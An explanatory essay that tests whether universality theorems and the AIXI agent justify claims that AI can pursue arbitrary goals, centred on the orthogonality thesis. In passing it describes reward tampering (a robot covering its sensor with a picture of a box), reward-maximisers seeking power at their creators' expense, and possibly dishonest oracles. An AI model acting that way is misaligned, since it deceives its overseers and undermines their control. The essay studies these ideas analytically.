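# Do universality theorems from computation justify claims about general goal pursuit?

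## What universality theorems say and what pursuing a goal means

A universality theorem proves that one system, or one family of systems, covers every member of a large class, such as all computations or all continuous functions. Arguments about advanced AI draw on three of these theorems. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that a single machine can run any program. In the late 1980s George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others proved that neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, from the 1960s, gives some starting weight to every computable hypothesis about the world. People who make these arguments reason that a system that can compute anything could pursue any goal, and some conclude that it will. Neither conclusion follows without further premises, because the theorems are not about goals.

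### Pursuing a goal

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong concedes that it is tricky to decide whether something has goals at all. He uses only an informal test, given in a footnote, under which something counts as having goals when it reaches "similar outcomes from very different starting positions". By this test, a machine that makes ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals.

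A warehouse robot with a camera, wheels and a gripper is told to bring a certain box to room 12. The box may be on the loading dock or behind a shelf, the robot may start in different corridors, and a pallet sometimes blocks the way. The robot passes the test if it gets the box to room 12 nearly every time. A machine that replays a fixed list of wheel movements may deliver the box from one starting point but drive into a wall from all the others. It fails the test, although an observer who saw only the successful run could not tell it apart from the robot.

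The test has two gaps. First, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, but few people would say the marble has a goal. Requiring the outcome to survive obstacles helps, because a ridge across the bowl stops the marble, while the robot drives round the pallet. Second, the test can leave open which goal fits. If room 12 is the room nearest the charging station, the deliveries fit the goal "take boxes to the charger" equally well, until someone moves the charger. Goal pursuit, then, is behaviour that brings about similar outcomes from different starting points and despite obstacles. It comes in degrees, and this definition applies regardless of what happens inside the system.

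### Turing's universal machine

Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) describes a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. A finite table fixes its behaviour. For each internal state and each symbol under the reading head, the table gives the symbol to print, the direction to move and the next state. Each machine does one job. An early example in the paper has four states and prints alternating 0s and 1s for ever.

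The proof depends on the fact that the table is itself a string of symbols. Turing coded the rows as letters and the letters as digits, so the alternating machine becomes a single 47-digit number. Another machine can read a coded table from its own tape, look up the row that applies, carry it out and go back for the next. Hence there is "a single machine which can be used to compute any computable sequence". If the coded table of a machine T is written at the start of the tape, this universal machine prints what T would print. In modern notation, there is one computable function u of two variables such that, for every computable function f, some number e gives u(e, x) = f(x) for every x (u(e, x) is undefined where f(x) is). The number e is the program. Computer scientists call a system that can do this Turing-complete, or computationally universal, and nearly all programming languages qualify.

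This theorem compares Turing machines only with other Turing machines. The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church put forward independently, is the separate claim that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, yields its result in finitely many steps, can be followed by a person with paper and pencil, and takes no insight or ingenuity to follow. Turing called the thesis "my contention" and thought that any argument for it had to be an appeal to intuition, though the philosopher Saul Kripke and a few others have since argued that it can be proved mathematically. Most of the support for it comes from two other findings. Every effective method that anyone has checked is Turing-computable, and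 the rival definitions of computability all pick out the same class of functions. The thesis is very well supported, but it covers only what people can do by rote.

Popular versions claim more. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that Turing's results entail that a standard computer, with the right program and enough memory and time, can display "any systematic pattern of responses to the environment whatsoever". If Turing had shown this, a computer could follow any policy, meaning a rule that specifies what an agent does after each possible history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he proved only that his universal machine can compute whatever some Turing machine can compute. There are more policies than programs, because programs can be put in a numbered list, as Turing's coding shows, while rules for responding to histories of every length cannot. This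 limit hardly matters for the warehouse robot. With finitely many camera images, finitely many movements and a fixed working life, any policy it could follow would fit in a finite lookup table, though it is hard to find a table that makes the robot deliver boxes.

Inferring from the Church-Turing thesis that mental processes are computable is a similar overreach. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls this the Church-Turing fallacy. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher describes being astonished to find this inference in an encyclopedia entry on artificial intelligence under their own name.

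### The universal approximation theorem

A neural network consists of simple units. Each takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds an offset and passes the result through a fixed curve. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with a single layer of such units between input and output. His curve σ is a sigmoid, which tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. The output of the network is

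G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N),

where x is the list of inputs, N is the number of units, and the α, y and θ are adjustable weights and offsets. Now take any continuous function f on the unit cube, meaning that every input lies between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε > 0. The theorem guarantees a network of this form with |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point of the cube.

The reason is easy to see with one input. A very steep sigmoid is nearly a step. A step up followed by a step down makes a block, and narrow blocks of the right heights, side by side, closely approximate any continuous curve. Cybenko's own proof is by contradiction. If the networks could not get close to some continuous function, a standard result of functional analysis would give a way of weighting the points of the cube, positively and negatively but not zero everywhere, under which every possible unit averages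 out to zero. Cybenko shows that no such weighting exists. The proof therefore establishes that a suitable network exists, but does not show how to build it or how large it must be. Cybenko wrote that he had "focused only on existence", and he strongly suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved a similar theorem by another route and extended it to practically any function that comes up in applications, in the weaker sense that large errors become improbable. They concluded that if a network fails at a task, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. This correctly separates what a network can represent from what it learns. Hornik (1991) blurs this distinction in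 the abstract of a follow-up paper by writing that continuous mappings "can be learned", although the result concerns which functions networks can approximate.

The theorem also has conditions that casual summaries omit. Someone has to choose the target function first. The inputs must stay within a bounded region, outside which the network may do anything, and there is no limit on how many units the network may need. The target function must also be continuous, but many decisions are not. At a junction, for example, the robot turns left or right, with nothing in between. Cybenko has a further theorem for such decisions, under which the share of misclassified inputs can be made as small as one likes. It doesn't specify where those inputs lie, so they could all be at a junction the robot passes every morning.

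### Solomonoff's universal prior

Solomonoff's result is about prediction. A forecaster who learns from data needs a prior, a set of weights on hypotheses before any data arrive, and Solomonoff wanted one that rules out no computable hypothesis. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* describes it by way of coin flips. Feed a universal machine a random string of zeros and ones as its program, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x. A given program p of length ℓ(p) comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

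M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

Only "minimal" programs are included, to avoid counting both a program and its longer extensions. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1 in 1,024 and a 30-bit program about one in a billion, so short programs dominate. The forecaster predicts the next bit after x by dividing the probability of x followed by that bit by the probability of x, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) explains.

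The prior is universal because of a bound that follows from Turing's universal machine. Let T be any machine that produces data, possibly with some randomness, and let P_T(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. The chance that the coin flips begin with the code of T, which is L bits long, is 2^(−L). If they do, the universal machine then behaves as T. Therefore M(x) ≥ 2^(−L) · P_T(x) for every x, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states. Taking logarithms shows that not knowing T in advance adds at most L bits of surprise in total. If 100 bits suffice to describe the process behind the data, a forecaster who uses M loses at most 100 bits more than one who knew the process from the start, even over a million observations.

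No program can compute the prior, so in practice one can only approximate it. Vitanyi, Legg and Hutter (2007) call this its main drawback. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) appeals to the Church-Turing thesis to conclude that the computable hypotheses include "essentially any conceivable natural environment". But the thesis is about what a person can calculate with pencil and paper, so it doesn't establish that nature is computable. That may well be true, but it is a conjecture about physics. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects to calling the prior universal, because every prior expresses inductive assumptions and nothing can justify those absolutely. This objection doesn't affect the bound, which guarantees only that M does nearly as well as every member of a stated class, though the choice of class remains an assumption.

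### Three readings of "any goal"

"It could pursue any goal" can mean quite different things. Suppose the warehouse has forty rooms.

On one reading, "one agent per goal", every goal has some agent that pursues it. If each goal is to reach one of forty rooms, forty robots, each built for a different room, make this true. On a stronger reading, "one agent for all goals", a single agent can pursue any of the goals, like a robot that goes to whichever room number the operator types on its keypad. The two readings differ in the order of "for every" and "there is". The stronger reading implies the weaker one, because the keypad robot becomes an agent for a particular room when its keypad is left set to that room's number. The converse fails because none of the forty single-room robots can take a room number and act on it. With infinitely many goals, no finite number of single-goal robots would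 be enough even for the weaker reading.

A third claim, about one particular system and its history, is that this trained robot will acquire some goal that nobody chose for it. For example, after months of training on room 12, it might seek the charger. This is a prediction about what a training process produces, so we can't tell whether it is true from the order of the quantifiers or from knowing which robots are possible.

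Set side by side, the three theorems differ in the same respect.

| Theorem | Order of the quantifiers | What changes from case to case |
|---|---|---|
| Universal machine | There is one machine such that, for every Turing machine T, some program makes it do what T does | The program |
| Universal approximation | For every continuous function on the cube and every tolerance, there is a network that comes within the tolerance | The network, in size and weights |
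| Universal prior | There is one prior M such that, for every computable hypothesis, M(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability which that hypothesis gives to x | The fraction |

Turing proved that one universal machine can run any program. This appeals to people who expect a single agent for all goals because it has the same form, but the theorem is about programs rather than goals. The universal machine can run a program that gets boxes to room 12, but the theorem doesn't help anyone write that program.

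Universal approximation has the one-per-case form, since a network with fixed weights computes a single function. But if the room number from the keypad is another input, a single network may serve all forty rooms, provided that one continuous function maps room number and camera image to the right movement. Someone still has to show that such a function exists and that its inputs can express all the goals in question.

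The universal prior is also one-for-all, here over hypotheses about the environment. It would help the robot guess where an unfamiliar corridor leads, but it doesn't determine which room the robot should head for. AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter built on this prior, gets its goal from a separate reward signal.

### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known claim about AI and arbitrary goals is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). As Armstrong quotes him, intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, unlike a means such as money.

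Taken literally, the thesis is false, as Armstrong, who defends it, points out. An agent that wants to be much less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had to consult it. He therefore argues for the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal of feasible complexity that does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also grants that his case for agents that could exist in theory does not prove the thesis for agents that people could build.

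All of this belongs to the one-agent-per-goal reading. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky says the claim has the form "there exists at least one possible agent such that…" and ranges over the whole space of possible designs. The thesis can therefore be true even if a particular design is unable to take on many goals. The weak form is that if a goal is tractable, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need be no more complicated or inefficient than the goal itself requires. Yudkowsky distinguishes both from what he calls inevitablist theses, such as the claim that any AI will come to pursue only its own survival. The orthogonality thesis is incompatible with that kind of inevitability, but it doesn't predict which goals a given laboratory's systems will have.

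### The inference in use

López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024), in *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, list Turing completeness, universal approximation and Hutter's AIXI among the theoretical supports for "Broadly Capable AI", their neutral label for what others call artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. They argue that Turing completeness leads to universal approximation and then to Bayesian inference, which is supposed to give AI a pathway to simulate, learn and reason. They connect learning with universal approximation, but that theorem proves only that a suitable approximation exists, not that a system can learn it. They supply most of the needed caveats themselves. Turing completeness helps only if human cognition reduces to algorithms, universal approximation does not address generalisation, AIXI is intractable, and other theorems, including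 Gödel's and Rice's, set limits. Even if every caveat were met, their conclusion would concern what such a system could do and leave open what goals it would pursue.

A commenter on an online forum argued that the orthogonality thesis is a special case of the idea that people will ultimately be able to create whatever they can imagine, and gave Turing completeness as one of the reasons. But a universal machine needs a program, and imagining a brilliant mind devoted to paperclips does not yet provide one. The same commenter found the thesis misleading rather than wrong, because what people can imagine differs from what evolution tends to produce. That complaint is sound, and it applies to training as well, because showing that an agent is possible does not show that some process will produce it.

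### From universality to goals

An argument from a universality theorem to a conclusion about goals needs four steps, and all four apply to the warehouse robot. First, some program or setting of weights must represent the required behaviour from every relevant starting point. The theorems apply directly to this step, as long as the behaviour is computable or, for networks, close enough to continuous. Second, a programmer or training method must find that program or setting with the data and computing time available.

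The robot must then be disposed to pursue the goal. It might have a perfect map of the building and answer every question about the best route to room 12, yet still leave the box on the loading dock. Finally, it has to succeed, which depends on more than computation. No program can get the box into room 12 if the door is narrower than the box.

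## The argument from universal agents

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned Solomonoff's prior into an agent, AIXI, by adding a reward to maximise and a way to plan for it. AIXI is the strongest reason to think that a universality theorem supports a claim about general goal pursuit, because the same formula defines it whatever earns the reward and whichever computable world it is in.

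### How AIXI chooses an action

In Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), an agent interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent performs an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime of m cycles. If it knew how its environment worked, it would only have to compare policies and follow the one with the highest expected total reward. Hutter calls this part unremarkable because it is ordinary decision theory.

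AIXI isn't given a model of its environment, so it starts with every computable one. Each candidate is a program q that reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. A program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), as in Solomonoff's prior, except that the programs respond to actions. After every cycle, AIXI discards the programs whose output would have differed from the observations and rewards it received. The remaining programs keep their weights, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives the same probabilities as Bayes' rule.

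Planning comes next. In cycle k, AIXI compares every policy p that agrees with the actions it has already taken, and gives each a score:

S(p) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q) over all programs q that fit the history,

where V(p, q) = r_k + … + r_m is the total reward that policy p would collect in environment q from the current cycle k to the last cycle m, and r_i stands for the reward in cycle i. AIXI takes the next action of the policy with the highest score, observes the reply and repeats the whole calculation. An equivalent version of the formula goes cycle by cycle, alternating between the best action and an average over the possible replies. Some later versions, such as the one in *Quantum AIXI* (2025), also multiply rewards by a discount factor, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes.

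No computer can run AIXI exactly, so Hutter defined AIXItl, a computable version. He shows that, by a related measure, it is at least as good as any agent with a program of at most l bits and at most t steps of computing time per cycle. AIXItl's computing time per cycle grows as t · 2^l. For programs of 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, that is roughly 10^30 times t.

### A worked example

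Suppose the warehouse robot runs on AIXI and has reached a junction with one cycle left. Action a is to turn left and action b is to turn right. Only two environments still fit the history, with programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. The upper half of the table gives the rewards. In the lower half, the operator has changed only what the robot is rewarded for.

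| | Reward in the first environment (0.8) | Reward in the second environment (0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards, action a | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Original rewards, action b | 0.3 | 1 | 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.44 |
| New rewards, action a | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| New rewards, action b | 1 | 0.3 | 0.80 + 0.06 = 0.86 |

The robot turns left with the original rewards (0.8 vs. 0.44) and right with the new ones (0.86 vs. 0.2). Its beliefs about the building and its planning method are the same in both cases, so the change in reward alone reverses the choice.

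In AIXI, the environment's program outputs the rewards, so changing the rewards means changing the program. The table assumes that the new programs are still 3 and 5 bits long. A goal with a complicated reward rule generally needs a longer program, which AIXI gives less weight at the start, so it needs more evidence to learn what the goal is.

The same calculation can also lead the robot to explore, without a separate bonus for curiosity. Suppose the rewards are the original ones, but there is a third action, c, which earns 0.85 in either environment. With one cycle left, c is best. With two cycles left, the robot learns nothing by playing c first, so it can expect 0.85 twice, or 1.7. If it plays a first, it learns from the reward which environment it is in, and can then earn 1 in the second cycle. The expected total is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so a is the better first action.

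Scaled-down versions of AIXI can be run. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a single agent of this kind learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. These games are small, but they show one agent pursuing several goals, with only the reward specifying which.

### In what sense AIXI is best

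AIXI gets the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This follows almost directly from its definition. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that it does not mean AIXI gets the highest reward in each environment. No agent could get the highest reward in all of them. Hutter describes two worlds in which the same first action leads to reward forever in one and no reward ever in the other, so an agent that doesn't know which world it is in cannot be sure of doing well.

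Hutter expected a stronger claim to hold, that AIXI is universally optimal. This means that it can learn any learnable task and that no program learns significantly faster. Six years later, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still made this claim conditional on whether the theorems about prediction carry over to agents. In general they do not, because a badly chosen universal prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes.

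### Intelligence as average reward

Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, built a definition of intelligence on the same average. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent therefore needs a way to learn its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one, and explaining it in words would require language, which even a clever dog lacks. They chose to convey the goal through reward, as a trainer does by giving a dog treats. The dog's goal is always the treat in a narrow sense, but it is flexible in a broader sense because the trainer can reward any trick.

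The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ) over all environments μ in the class E.

E contains the computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very low score because chess is a single environment with a small weight. An agent that only keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher because it gets some reward in many environments. AIXI has the highest possible score, but this is not independent evidence of its merits, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI's equations.

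Legg and Hutter illustrate their measure of intelligence with a game. A questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?", and a player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player says yes every time, but doesn't know that saying yes to this one will get them shot. Legg and Hutter hold that yes is still the intelligent answer, even though a less intelligent player might survive by saying no. Their measure is meant to identify agents that do what is likely to work, even if those agents sometimes fail.

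The choice of weights is open to dispute. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that reason, though it supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments. The weights also matter for goal pursuit, because an environment whose shortest program has 1,000 bits can add at most 2^(−1000) to the score. Two agents with practically the same Υ may therefore perform completely differently on one complicated task, and most tasks that people care about are complicated.

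### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong uses AIXI to defend the orthogonality thesis. He defines intelligence as efficiency at achieving goals in varied situations, regardless of how the agent works internally. His narrower version of the thesis excludes goals that are too complex to use or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. It still allows impossible goals, because an agent can try to disprove a law of logic even though it will fail.

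For any remaining measurable goal, we can define a reward signal that is positive when the goal is met and zero otherwise. AIXI plans for that signal as well as it would for any other, so for every measurable goal there is, at least in theory, an extremely intelligent agent that pursues it. Armstrong adds that AIXI is more successful than any other agent up to a finite constant. That claim is too strong, given Hutter's two worlds, but the argument requires only an agent that is highly capable on average.

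AIXI cannot exist, so Armstrong needs a second step to reach agents that can. He imagines an AIXI-like being, with impossible resources, that must design and train an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish the being's own goal. The being would produce the physically possible agent that is most effective at that goal. The designer's impossibility doesn't matter, because if the design works in the thought experiment, the designed agent is possible.

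Anyone who rejects the thesis, Armstrong argues, must hold that there is some goal G for which all of the following are true:

- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
- A highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would fail too.
- A human society with great resources and a strong motive to achieve G could not do so.
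- Neither could any alien society.
- No pattern of reinforcement learning would train an efficient agent to follow G.
- No evolutionary pressure would produce one.

Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, especially the fourth, since human societies have pursued almost everything. He also says that the later claims all derive from the first, so a denier has only one claim to defend, and the other six illustrate how much it implies. The first claim is easy to defend for some goals. If G is too hard for anyone, every claim on the list is true in the sense that, unsurprisingly, nobody achieves G. The list has force only for goals that capable agents could make progress on if they tried.

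### What the designer would build

The same problem affects the designer. It would deliver the best feasible agent for G, but that agent need not be very capable. A bolt may keep a cupboard shut about as well as anything else could, and if a goal can't be achieved, the best agent for it may do no better than an inert object.

Even for a goal that sounds demanding, the designer might work out what to do in advance. If it can foresee exactly where the box and the pallets will be, it could send the machine that replays a fixed list of wheel movements. That machine would deliver the box every time and still fail the test for having a goal. The designer has a reason to build something adaptable only if it cannot foresee the circumstances, or if a list covering them all would be too long.

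This step also hardly depends on the universal agent. There are only finitely many designs below a given size, so at least one must score highest under any scoring rule, whether or not anything like AIXI could find it. The thought experiment makes it easier to picture a best design, but how good that design is depends on physics and on the goal.

The argument can be repaired by adding the premise that some feasible agent is highly capable in general and could be paid or instructed to work towards G. The best feasible agent for G is then at least as good at G as this one. If G is open-ended, so that more skill keeps producing more of what G requires, the best agent must be very capable. Armstrong assumes throughout that human-level AI is possible, which supplies much of the premise.

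He also has an argument that relies on it more explicitly. An oracle, in his sense, is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of decisions. A human-level AI with goal G could ask a connected oracle what each of its options would lead to, then choose the one that serves G best. The combined system would pursue G with superhuman skill. This argument is better than the designer argument because it starts with a capable system and adds the goal afterwards, but it assumes that an oracle would answer honestly whatever G was.

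AIXI has a slot for its goal, but capable agents that could exist in our world might not. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) classes AIXItl as physically infeasible and argues that general intelligence with limited resources relies heavily on combining different kinds of learning, so that one can make progress where another is stuck. If this is right, a feasible general agent differs from AIXI in more than size, and the ease of swapping AIXI's reward is weak evidence about how easily anyone could swap that agent's goal.

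### From rewards to other goals

Armstrong's pairing of goals with rewards is also incomplete, because AIXI plans for the reward signal rather than the goal. If the robot could get the reward for a delivery by covering the sensor in room 12 with a picture of a box, AIXI would do so whenever that was easier. Yudkowsky makes the related point that AIXItl can pursue only direct functions of its sense data, and that it would be hard to redesign it to pursue a goal such as creating large diamonds in the world. He does not regard this as an objection to the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that some agent be possible for each goal.

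In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) widen the range of goals that AIXI can have. They do this partly because they worry that a reward-maximising AIXI would seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose to give. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function u, which assigns a number to a whole history of actions and observations. The agent then follows the policy with the highest expected u under the universal prior, and the environments need not produce rewards.

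Their theorem requires u to be continuous, meaning that a long enough opening stretch of the history determines its value to any desired precision. A function that gives the robot 1/2 for delivering a box on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on is continuous, because after ten days all later deliveries together can add less than a thousandth. A function that gives 1 if the robot ever delivers a box and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because after any number of days without a delivery the value could still be either 0 or 1. Every continuous u has an optimal policy, but some discontinuous ones do not.

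The extension raises a problem that was hidden in the reward-based version. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop printing, so they predict only the beginning of a history. One interpretation is that the agent dies at that point, so u must assign a value to histories that end there. Wyeth and Hutter instead propose treating the missing predictions as ignorance about what comes next, and they study an agent that assumes the worst in such cases. With non-negative rewards that can be zero, this reproduces the usual AIXI. They call their analysis exploratory and leave open whether such pessimism is justified.

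Using utility functions instead of rewards lets the agent have any of a very large class of goals, but each goal is still about the agent's own history of actions and observations. A robot whose utility function u depends on what its camera shows can still satisfy u with a picture of a box instead of a real one. The change also replaces a single AIXI agent, which learns what to pursue from its reward signal, with a separate agent for each u. These agents all share the same prior and planning method.

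Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, also suits these agents poorly because it counts only reward. An agent that plans superbly to make paperclips but ignores its reward channel would have a low Υ. The thesis that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence therefore needs another measure, such as how well an agent would achieve whatever goal it has.

### Does an unusual goal cost anything extra?

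Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis is that pursuing a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it. He imagines aliens who offer a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips a plan would produce, or searching for a plan that produces many. They would still remember to eat, and they would do scientific research if it led to more paperclips. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same questions, so it should be able to do at least as well as people who make paperclips for the money.

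The claim covers only tractable goals. Yudkowsky's example of an intractable one is to make a cryptographic checksum of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible, which nobody could do for any payment. But he says it would count against the thesis if an agent found paperclips easy to make and yet had special trouble remaining a paperclip maker while it examined and modified itself. The strong form is therefore a substantive claim, because a defender can't blame every failure on the difficulty of the goal.

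AIXI supports the claim in one respect, since changing the rewards in the worked example did not make planning any harder. But AIXI has unlimited computing power and never modifies itself, so it cannot show how agents with limited computing power would fare when they modify themselves. Yudkowsky points to formulas for agents that reason about their own successors. These formulas also allow any utility function, although as of early 2017 the agents' computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. He knows of no reason why researchers could make such agents efficient for one goal but not for another.

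The lack of a known reason is some evidence, but not proof. Yudkowsky reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to the opposite possibility, that only some tractable goals would be stable in powerful agents with limited resources. For instance, training might be able to adequately supervise only goals that are direct functions of sense data. Theorems about unbounded agents do not settle this disagreement, which is about bounded agents that can change themselves.

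### Universal AI as the end of a scale

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter and mostly work at Google DeepMind, use the theory to think about what might come after human-level AI. They place systems on a continuum of Legg-Hutter intelligence. They use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a system roughly as capable as the median human at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. AIXI is at the far end of the continuum, which computable systems can approach but never reach.

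Genewein and colleagues also see a connection between AIXI and current methods. Training a large model to predict vast amounts of text can be seen as a limited approximation to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, and AIXI suggests adding planning. AIXI starts with no data, so in this comparison it corresponds to an architecture together with its training method, rather than to a finished language model, which has already seen its data. They consider it an open question whether the software that turns today's models into agents, or further training with rewards, supplies the planning. They conclude that the case for taking current methods all the way to superintelligence is "neither complete nor conclusive".

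Brute-force approximations to AIXI need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily, and researchers have not yet turned the theory into practical algorithms that scale. AIXI also assumes that its environment is computable but is itself uncomputable, so it cannot represent itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world, although a recent extension of the theory addresses this. An average over all computable worlds may also be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in the actual world.

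The scale measures how well a system does when someone supplies the reward. A system could score higher by getting better at whatever task it is given, and we could not tell from its score what it pursues when nobody is rewarding it.

### Possible and likely

Critics of the orthogonality thesis complain that people mistake a claim about what is possible for one about what is likely. The name adds to the confusion, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated. Armstrong's wording adds to it too. He writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals, which can mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that no combination is much more likely than another. His arguments support only the first meaning. A reader who assumes the second, and notes that few possible goals are good for people, might conclude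 that an advanced AI will almost certainly have a bad one.

Armstrong does not draw this conclusion. He expects particular teams to build the first advanced AIs, using particular methods and probably aiming at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is useful to them mainly as a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals. Most developers want systems that do what people ask. If such goals are about as easy to instil as any others, most systems may have them, even though agents with every other goal remain possible. If some unintended goal is much easier to instil, many systems may have that one instead. AIXI's formula is equally compatible with both outcomes because it does not specify the reward.

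## The argument from the computer analogy

AIXI shows that a single formula can serve any reward, but nobody can build it. In *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, Liron Shapira argues that the AI systems that people do build will inevitably converge on one kind of engine that takes any goal as input, just as electronics converged on general-purpose chips that run any program.

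### From circuits to chips

In 1976, the arcade game Breakout ran on circuits that could only play Breakout. By the time Pac-Man reached the arcades, according to Shapira, an informed observer could tell that games were moving to general chips, with the gameplay in software. Someone who had seen only Breakout's circuit board could have wrongly concluded that every video game needs its own logic circuits. Word processors, spreadsheets and kitchen appliances also moved to general chips. A microwave oven now contains a chip that can run any program, with one program installed, which counts down the seconds. An electric toothbrush also has a general chip with one program installed.

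Shapira's explanation is that all these products processed information, and the older tools did it clumsily. He also thinks universality is hard to avoid in a complex system. For example, CSS, the language that controls the fonts and layout of web pages, turned out to be Turing-complete, even though styling a page does not require it.

He expects AI to repeat this history, because today's tools are still clumsy at getting people the outcomes they want. He calls an AI "goal-complete" if it takes any goal as input and outputs actions that "effectively steer the future toward that goal". Such an AI could work towards any other AI's goal, just as a universal Turing machine can carry out any other machine's computation. This is the strong reading of "any goal", in which one agent can pursue every goal, like the warehouse robot that goes to whichever room number the operator types.

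Shapira offers two pieces of evidence that AI is heading this way. First, he says humans are already goal-complete, since they can take almost any goal and very often bring the world closer to it. Second, OpenAI's GPT-4, released earlier in 2023, gave satisfying answers to a large share of all requests people could put into words, a far wider range than any earlier program could handle.

The human example shows that a physical system with limited resources can pursue a very wide range of goals, which AIXI could not show. It doesn't show that such a system will pursue any goal it is given, since people often refuse. GPT-4 is weaker evidence, because in 2023 it mostly answered questions and seldom acted on the answers. Later agents do much more, but experiments have to establish how widely and reliably they succeed.

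### A forecast and a theorem

Shapira's analogy combines a claim about engineering with a claim about mathematics. The engineering claim is that manufacturers abandoned dedicated circuits for general chips, and that AI developers will make a similar choice. Turing proved in 1936 that one machine could run any program, but Breakout still had dedicated circuits forty years later, so his theorem cannot explain when manufacturers switched. They switched once chips were cheap and dependable enough to put in a toy. The games did not need universality either. As Shapira points out, Breakout's behaviour is not Turing-complete, but even games that simple moved to general chips. Manufacturers switched because of cost and convenience, so their choice supports a forecast about AI only to the extent that a general goal engine would also be cheap and convenient.

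If someone proved the mathematical claim, it would be as certain as any theorem. A theorem of goal-completeness might state that there is one AI that, given a description of any goal in some large class, achieves that goal about as well as any other AI could. Shapira neither states nor proves such a theorem.

Turing's proof would be hard to adapt to goals, because a goal specifies only the result and not, as a program does, what to do at every step. For example, the goal "box in room 12" doesn't include a route. An operator could instead load the complete program of a robot that delivers boxes, but then someone has already worked out how to deliver them. Whether running that program counts as pursuing the goal is a separate question.

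Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, drew on the same theorem in a public dispute with Yann LeCun in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner, had called human generality an illusion. Hassabis replied that brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines, whose architecture can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". This goes beyond Turing's theorem, which shows that a universal machine can run any program it is given, not that it can find the program from data.

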